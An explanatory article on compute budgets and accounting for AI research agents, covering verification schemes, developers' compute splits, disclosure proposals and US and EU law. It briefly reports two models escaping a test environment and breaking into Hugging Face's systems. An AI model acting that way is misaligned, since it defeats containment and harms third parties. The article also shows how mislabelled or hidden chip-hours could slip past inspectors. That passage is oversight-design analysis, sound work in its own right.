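# Compute accounting and declared budgets for internal AI research

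## What a compute budget for AI research is

A compute budget for AI research is the amount of computing that an AI developer, or a state responsible for the developers on its territory, declares it will assign to AI systems that help build better AI systems. In this field, "compute" means computing capacity and its use. Some proposals would only require the developer to disclose the figure. Others would require a report once the figure passes a certain level, or would forbid the developer to exceed that level.

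### Chips, training and inference

Large AI models run on specialised processors, called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. They differ from the graphics card in a gaming computer mainly in how fast they exchange data with each other, which lets thousands of them work on a single problem. Developers own or rent these chips in data centers, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and networking.

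The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by running hundreds or thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to compute an output from an input. It splits into many small jobs that need far less traffic between chips than a training run does. Much of the same hardware can do either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Because fungible chips can move easily between uses, a developer can readily comply with a budget or evade it.

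An AI research agent is a model that works in a loop. It reads code, writes a change, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and each step uses inference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and describes ways AI could take over part of each. An agent that tests a new training method uses chips for the inference with which it writes the code and reads the outcome, and also for the experiment, which may occupy many more chips than the agent does. Only the agent's inference is internal research inference, meaning inference that a developer runs for its own AI research. When the same model answers a paying customer, that is external inference.

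### Why research inference became a matter for policy

Coding agents have begun to let laboratories do more research without hiring more researchers. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's expectation that his company will have an automated AI researcher by 2028. They point out that once a model can do a researcher's task, many copies can work in parallel and around the clock, as long as there are chips to run them on. Because chips can then substitute for staff, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists a developer's inference spending on AI research, compared with its human researchers' salaries, as one measure of how much AI contributes to the work.

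*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the substitution formally. In its model, a developer divides research tasks between a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips running copies of its best model, but some tasks can only be done by humans. A 1 percent rise in the technology level increases the research that each unit of compute supplies by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks reserved for humans by μ percent. The gain in research per unit of compute complicates budgeting, because a cap fixed in chip-hours permits more research whenever models need less compute to run. If inference efficiency doubles, 10,000 chips can run as many agents as 20,000 did before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise treats inference efficiency as the measure of software progress that translates most directly into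 the size of an automated workforce.

It is less clear how much a limit on research inference would slow progress, because research also needs experiments. The effect depends on how readily cognitive labour can replace research compute, and vice versa, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it in two ways and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. If that is right, additional agents speed up research even when experimental compute is fixed, and a cap on agents would slow it. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, making the two strong complements. If so, a laboratory short of chips for experiments gains little from additional agents, and a cap on their inference alone might have little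 effect until very few agents were left. Both estimates use limited data about research compute and wages, so the size of a cap should not depend heavily on either.

It is also unclear whether automation has sped up AI progress so far. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy think tank, reviewed the evidence and found empirical support for the claim that companies are automating more and more of their research. The evidence that this has affected the pace of progress was mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new and higher trend in capabilities, but independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. The case for a budget therefore rests largely on what may happen as humans do a smaller share of the work.

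### The parts of a budget regime

A regime begins with the developer declaring how much computing went, or will go, to each use over a given period. The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour, though any text that uses it must say whether it means hours when the chip was available or hours when it was working. An alternative is to count the individual floating-point operations (FLOP) that the chips perform.

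The declaration gets its legal force from a number, which can be a cap, a floor or a reporting threshold. A cap is the maximum compute for a use, a floor is the minimum, and a reporting threshold is a level the developer may exceed but must report exceeding. The regulator also needs a record that the developer did not write, such as a chip inventory, a cloud provider's bill or electricity meter readings. Two records kept honestly will rarely agree exactly, so the rules have to set a tolerance, which is the largest gap inspectors will accept. The rules also need a consequence for a larger gap or a broken limit, which can be an inspection, a fine or, between states, the other side's release from its own obligations.

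A proposal can lack one of these parts and still look complete. For example, "No more than 10 percent of compute for research agents" sets a limit but does not specify what the 10 percent is a share of, what period it covers, or who would know whether the limit was exceeded.

### The accounting identity

All the chips a developer has, multiplied by the hours in the period, give the most chip-hours it could have used. Every one of those hours went somewhere:

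available chip-hours = training + experiments + internal research inference + external inference + idle and lost time + unexplained difference

or, in symbols,

C = T + E + R + X + L + U

Here L covers hours in which chips were idle, broken, restarting or waiting for other chips. An inspector calculates U by subtracting the declared uses and known losses from C, rather than measuring it directly. The equation always balances because U absorbs any error in the other terms, so the useful information is the size of U. Verification specialists call this kind of calculation compute accounting. Ideally, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the declared uses would account for all the computing that took place.

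Take an invented developer with 100,000 chips and a period of 30 days. Each chip is available for 720 hours, so C is 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the books for the month look like this:

| Use | Symbol | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of available hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T | 25.20 | 35% |
| Experiments | E | 14.40 | 20% |
| Internal research inference | R | 7.20 | 10% |
| External inference | X | 18.00 | 25% |
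| Idle and lost time | L | 5.76 | 8% |
| Unexplained difference | U | 1.44 | 2% |
| Available | C | 72.00 | 100% |

An unexplained 2 percent of the fleet's compute is 1.44 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running nonstop all month. That is small relative to the whole fleet, but it equals a fifth of the declared research inference, which is what the budget covers. If the developer were under a 10 percent cap and the missing hours had all gone to research agents, the true share would be 12 percent.

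The loss term needs as much scrutiny as the declared uses. If the developer claims that 8 percent of its hours were idle or lost when the real figure was 5 percent, the overstatement hides another 2.16 million chip-hours, equivalent to 3,000 chips, without increasing U.

Mislabelling is even harder to catch by addition. Suppose the developer records 3.6 million hours of its own research agents as external inference. Declared research inference stays at 7.2 million hours and U at 2 percent, while the true research figure is 10.8 million, or 15 percent of the fleet. The sum can reveal hours missing from the declaration, but not hours entered under the wrong heading. It also cannot reveal chips that the inventory left out of C, which some authors call dark compute.

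Economic models of the same choice usually omit these complications. Gan, for example, divides compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and requires the three shares to sum to one. That is enough to study how a laboratory should divide its chips, but an inspector who has to find out how the laboratory did divide them also needs the terms L and U.

### Where the idea came from

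The first proposals to monitor AI developers through their chips dealt with training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a "Verifier", a government or an international body, could establish that a developer, the "Prover", had not carried out a forbidden training run. Under this scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings, from which inspectors can confirm that the declared run would have produced those weights. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips large enough that they would probably detect a big violation. Shavit based the scheme on nuclear safeguards, where inspectors also have to tell permitted from forbidden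 uses of the same equipment. He listed the total chip-hours spent on a model among the quantities that a rule might govern.

Shavit's scheme does not extend to inference. He said that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, and he aimed his proposal at the creation of models. A budget for research inference poses a different problem, because a weight snapshot might identify the model on a chip, but the weights would be the same whether the model was answering a customer or debugging the code for its successor. The broader idea that carried over from his work was that chips can be counted, and that an outsider who can count them can test a developer's account of what it did.

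The best-known promise to reserve compute for a purpose came the same year from OpenAI. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. This was a floor, in the vocabulary above. The percentage applied to the compute secured by July 2023, so if the company's stock later doubled, the promised amount would be a tenth of the new total.

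OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, and researchers could request additional "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources, all anonymous, agreed on the shortfall but differed on when the trouble began. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

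A source told Kahn that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent, which matters more for budget design than the size of the shortfall. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or next to nothing for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise by May 2024. The pledge included a number but no schedule, outside record or penalty, so the public learned what happened to it from former insiders and the press.

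Limits on automated AI research became a wider political issue in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

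The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition deters each company and country from slowing down alone, according to the full text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

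The statement does not mention compute budgets or any other tool, and its signatories disagree about what the tools should be, according to comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the laboratories design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

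There are three main positions on the role compute budgets should play. The first is to require only disclosure. IFP and Chan and colleagues both want companies to report on the automation of their research, but neither would now impose a fixed limit on the compute used for it. The second is to set binding shares. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes legal minimums for the share of compute spent on serving outside customers and on published safety research, which would cap the share left for everything else. The third is to limit something other than the budget. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, does this with a treaty that bans large training runs and restricts certain research.

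## How AI companies divide their compute now

Any cap on research compute has to start from how developers divide their chips today. The fullest public record of this is Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026. US law requires this registration statement before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). They were $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

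### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic did not break this total down by how the chips were used. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes three accounting lines that include compute costs. Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and research, plus Claude's use inside the company. Sales and marketing includes the cut cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. The table separates Anthropic's figures from those Tom's Hardware calculated.

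| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
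| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Calculated from the first two rows |

The 27 percent for paying customers is a maximum because the calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as computing. The $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, is a minimum because it is what remains after subtracting both the cost of revenue and the highest plausible cost of free users. Gan also arrives at 27 percent for paying customers but leaves free users in the remainder, so his figure for everything else is at least 73 percent.

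Anthropic's half-yearly compute bill rose by $6.6 billion over the year. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, about 71 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and 21 percent went to paying customers. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and Gan puts paying customers' share for that year at no more than 38 percent. Subtracting the first-half figures gives a ceiling of about 35 percent for the second half, so the ceiling fell gradually, from 44 to 35 to 27 percent in successive half-years.

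Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3 times, and the company said in the filing that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy because it values the chips more highly in research. That seems a fair reading, since the company runs its compute as one pool and could have moved more of it to customers. If so, management chose the research share, and a rule that lowered it would take away compute that Anthropic values more than the sales it forgoes.

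The filing's split is also going out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute costs rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter they reached nearly $10 billion, more than in the entire first half, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so the proportions of early 2026 are a poor guide to how it will use that hardware.

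### Estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so outsiders have had to estimate its split. Gan cites two estimates by Epoch AI. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*, published in October 2025, put about three quarters of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending in research and development. The other estimate, from September 2026, put research and development at about half of the 2025 total. OpenAI's research share apparently fell while Anthropic's rose, but the size of the contrast is uncertain because the methods differ.

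Leaked accounts allow a rough check of Epoch's figures. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, and its research and development expense from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. Research and development expense can't be used as a measure of research compute. In 2025 it exceeded the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing for all purposes, so it presumably included a great deal of pay. Cost of revenue is more useful. If all of it was spent on computing, serving took 46 percent of the 2025 cloud bill and left 54 percent for everything else, close to Epoch's figure of half. The same calculation for 2024, when the cloud bill was $6.8 billion, leaves 61 percent, which fits Epoch's figure of three quarters only if a good part of the cost of revenue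 was spent on things other than computing.

The September 2026 estimate comes from a new dataset on who uses the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and counts the chips each developer can use, whoever owns them. For OpenAI, Epoch starts with the company's own figures for its computing capacity, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later, and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch adjusts the last figure for rounding and for a 10 percent chance that it includes cooling and other building loads. It then assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before, divides the power by what each type of server draws, and converts the result to H100-equivalents using the chips' rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

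The electricity method gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing reported cloud spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the electricity method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000. The electricity estimate is good enough to rank the companies or follow their growth, but it could not show on its own whether OpenAI had kept to a budget of 10 percent of its fleet. That budget would be 174,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 median, while the interval is 940,000 wide.

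The evidence for Anthropic's fleet is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had about 1.4 gigawatts, and treats the figure as possibly biased. Epoch's data on Anthropic's spending have held up better. Before the prospectus became known, Epoch used press reports of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025, with a range of $5.7 to $8.2 billion. The prospectus figure of $7.33 billion falls within that range.

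Epoch also had to decide whose compute to count when a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and books the revenue, so Epoch counts those chips as Anthropic's. They made up roughly 10 percent of its compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft served its models, so Epoch leaves them out, though they may have equalled a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The same kind of service therefore counts as external inference for Anthropic but is left out of OpenAI's total. A cap set as a percentage of total compute would be tighter or looser depending on which convention the regulator chose.

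### What is known about internal agents

None of these figures isolates the inference that a developer's research agents use. OpenAI has come closest to publishing that amount, by reporting the dollar value of inference used per researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices an outside customer would pay. For every day that a human researcher worked, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median reached $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile $23,000, up 62 and 105 percent from September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* derives its doubling rate from a fitted trend that allows growth to change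 pace partway through.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Answers about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but these suggest that the researchers would resist a tight cap on agents.

Converting the dollars into chips requires the hourly cost of a chip and the profit margin in the list prices, and neither is available for OpenAI. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 to rent one H100-equivalent, whether or not the chip was busy. At that price, $2,400 a day would rent 51 chips around the clock. But customers pay more than the computing costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. If OpenAI's list prices carry a similar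 margin, the median researcher's agents cost $360 a day to run and occupy about 8 chips. The chip count therefore differs more than sixfold between assuming no margin and assuming Anthropic's.

A hypothetical 1,000 OpenAI researchers, all using agents at the median rate, would occupy between 8,000 and 51,000 chips, or roughly 0.4 to 3 percent of the fleet that Epoch estimates for the end of 2025. The true share could be higher because usage at the 90th percentile is nearly ten times the median, or lower because the fleet has grown since then. Internal research inference may therefore still be a small part of the total, well under the 10 percent used in the earlier worked example. If it keeps doubling every month, even the low estimate would pass 10 percent of the same fleet within five months.

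The spending figures also leave out the experiments that agents start. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35 percent of tasks that involved launching them. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and the company cautioned that compute supply may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

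### Why the published figures cannot set a baseline

The first difficulty for a regulator is that spending does not convert reliably into chip-hours. Anthropic buys most of its capacity long in advance and records the expense when the capacity becomes available, even if demand has not caught up. Its accounts therefore include the cost of idle chips but do not list it separately. When demand exceeds capacity, the company buys short-term compute at a higher unit price, so a dollar can buy fewer hours in one month than in another. It also uses four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and does not disclose the proportions. Spending is also an unreliable way to compare companies' hardware. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to the figures in OpenAI's memo, Anthropic ended the year with about 75 percent as much power capacity.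 Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or that the two figures may rest on different accounting.

Compute used to serve free users can be counted as either serving or research. The choice has a modest effect at Anthropic, whose projected gross margin for 2025 was 50 percent counting only paying users and 47 percent counting all users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). It can still change a policy conclusion. In Gan's model, extra compute for safety work should come from capability research rather than from customers once research holds more than 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's research share is at least 73 percent if free users count as research, but that minimum falls to 66 percent using Tom's Hardware's estimate. Gan acknowledges that excluding Claude use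 by staff who do no research could bring the share below 64 percent. OpenAI has far more free users, with about 50 million subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, so its research share depends much more on how free use is classified.

The accounts are least informative about research agents. In the terms of the accounting identity, Anthropic's filing gives a dollar version of C and a ceiling on the part of X that customers pay for. The remainder includes training, experiments, research inference, lost time, and the use of Claude by the company's lawyers and salespeople. The $5.93 billion would be the same whether agents accounted for 1 percent of it or 40 percent. Anthropic may not keep the records needed to work out the agents' share. According to a passage of the filing that Gan quotes, it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".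 Its estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels covering a single week.

Developers could fill most of this gap by publishing one figure, the percentage of their available chip-hours that went to internal research inference each quarter. Because it is a share of hours, it would not change with list prices or rental contracts. It would also separate the agents from the training runs and experiments that are now counted with them. Advocates of disclosure already want developers to publish how they distribute their compute. OpenAI can evidently meter its researchers' agents, since it reports their spending by percentile. It would need to add up the agents' chip-hours and divide the total by its available chip-hours.

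## The case for disclosure without binding limits

People who favour disclosure without limits want governments to learn how much compute research agents use before deciding whether to restrict it. They argue that outsiders know little about how much the agents use or whether limiting it would slow AI progress, so a cap imposed now might do nothing, or might delay useful technology to avert a danger that would never have arisen. Reporting would burden developers less than a cap, because they already meter much of their compute. The government would see any surge in research inference in the reports and have a baseline for setting a limit, and if research inference stayed small, developers would only have done some extra paperwork.

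IFP also argues that if automated research begins to cause serious harm, the public will probably demand a response, and an unprepared government may choose a crude one, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centers. Such a ban would slow AI research, but it would also block new computing capacity that could be used to solve other problems.

### What developers would report

Chan and colleagues, who proposed 14 metrics of research automation in March 2026, have the most detailed plan for reporting compute. Under their metric for the distribution of compute, a developer would report how many FLOP went to pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. In the accounting identity, the first three, which are successive stages of training, add up to T. Evaluation and experimentation make up E, internal inference is R, and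 external deployment is X. The metric has no line for idle time because an idle chip performs no operations. An inspector comparing the report with a chip inventory would need that figure separately.

As agents take over work from human researchers, running them should take a growing share of compute. But research inference also rises when a company gets bigger, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with external inference. The invented developer in the earlier example used 7.2 million chip-hours for research agents and 18 million for customers, a ratio of 0.4. If it doubled its fleet and kept the same proportions, the ratio would still be 0.4. If the agents' hours doubled while the customers' hours stayed level, the ratio would rise to 0.8, which would suggest that automation had advanced.

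Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be misleading. If engineers then halved the compute each agent needs, the ratio would fall back to 0.4 even though just as many agents were working. Losing customers would raise the ratio even if nothing changed in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together, including the percentage of research spending that goes to compute.

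Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the compute metric as moderate to high. Developers probably track compute carefully already, since they must control costs and reserve hardware for pre-training months ahead. Sorting that compute by use is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automated classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' agent use support the higher rating, but "moderate" seems closer for Anthropic, which does not plan its compute by workload.

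The main obstacle is commercial sensitivity, which Chan and colleagues rate as high because the metric reveals a developer's resources relative to its rivals' and how productively it uses them. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate would protect the companies, but it could hide a sharp increase by a single developer, which is the case that matters most. Suppose five developers of equal size each use 10 percent of their compute on research agents, and one of them raises its share to 30 percent. The industry figure rises only from 10 to 14 percent. The government would therefore need each developer's figures, even if it published only the aggregate.

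Another weakness is that most of the proposed metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the chance to intervene may have narrowed by the time the numbers look worrying. Agent use at OpenAI has recently doubled roughly every month, and at that rate it would grow about eightfold between quarterly reports. Monthly reports would suit that pace better while it lasts, but even they might miss a sudden change. Research could be almost fully automated and still be held up by one human task, such as choosing the research direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the compute figures.

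### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP's August 2026 report links disclosure to a possible later response. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a developer crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society more resilient. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce, to draft these guidelines, including the thresholds. It does not think current automation justifies putting them into effect.

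In the meantime, IFP wants five kinds of information from developers:

1. General AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how performance improves with more computing.
2. Capabilities that bear directly on AI research, such as coding, running experiments and managing a research team.
3. What each company is automating, including how it divides its compute, how often humans review the agents' work and how far its internal models outperform its public ones.
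4. How the company manages the risks, and any incidents.
5. The documents that describe how its models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

IFP would leave the first three to voluntary publication and limit new legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the behaviour documents. It considers the secrecy concerns manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general science already, and because the public interest in what each company is automating outweighs commercial sensitivity. Some recent breakthroughs may still deserve protection.

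The compute breakdown would therefore be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with IFP's view that the public interest is extraordinary, because a company that kept its breakdown secret would face no penalty. The suggested categories are also too coarse for a research-inference budget. IFP lists several kinds of training, "non-training R&D activities" and commercial inference, so agents' inference would probably be grouped with experiments. Chan and colleagues' version separates the two. However, IFP also asks for the ratio of compute spent on AI-designed experiments to compute spent on human-designed ones, which Chan and colleagues do not. That ratio would capture some of the chips that agents use for experiments but don't run on.

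### Opposition to any limits

The Trump administration prefers to leave the matter to the companies. Donald Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC story reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call in September for an industry-wide slowdown. But the administration accepts some outside scrutiny. In June it issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, and in September it presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

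Others fear losing ground to China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. She was objecting to fifty different state laws, and the draft she co-sponsored would require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the federal government. Her remark is therefore an argument for one national rule and has little bearing on whether that rule should require reports.

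The China argument is stronger against a cap than against disclosure. A cap that bound only American developers would take chips away from their research while Chinese developers faced no such limit, and IFP concedes that enforcement at home alone could put US companies at a disadvantage. Disclosure would not reduce the chips available for research. It could still help a competitor by revealing what works, but a single percentage for research inference would show how heavily a company relies on agents without showing how to build better ones. If the company filed that figure confidentially with the Commerce Department, rivals would not see it.

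### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly concern how much computing trained a model, or how a developer manages risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the broadest US requirement to report computing capacity. Companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had stayed in force, the reports would have covered only part of C, the developer's total capacity, and not how the developer divided it.

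| Measure | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Information on compute or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second; models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked January 2025 | Location and power of clusters; training activities and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Training compute and energy use, for regulators on request |
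| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | Public risk framework covering internal use; regular risk summaries to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public risk framework covering internal models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Duties that increase with the developer's size | Pending in the House | Public framework; confidential summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 72 hours |
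| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability levels for the Commerce Department to set | Pending in the House | Reports of dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days |

None of these measures would reveal research inference. The EU figure covers the computing that went into a model, so it would not change however many research agents the developer later ran on it. SB 53 comes closer because it requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a developer could write that assessment without saying how many agents it runs. IFP points out that the California and New York laws require nothing specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

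The bills in Congress would improve on this for incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to say whether a serious incident involved internal use. It would also license competing organisations to verify that developers are adequately reducing catastrophic risk, and let the government revoke the licences of those that do poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers models that accelerate the development of more powerful AI, and would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Because reporting under that bill depends on what a model can do, a developer could increase its agents' compute tenfold without having anything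 new to report.

That gap may narrow in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, is reworking it to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A compute breakdown would fit naturally into such a requirement. Another pending bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Those reports could provide an independent record to compare with the compute breakdown. They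 would presumably include electricity use, but not what the chips were used for.

### Whether outsiders can check a disclosure

The main objection to disclosure is that readers cannot rely on figures nobody has checked. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures, or that companies hire such organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol.

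METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, conducted a review like this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR's researchers examined benchmark results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

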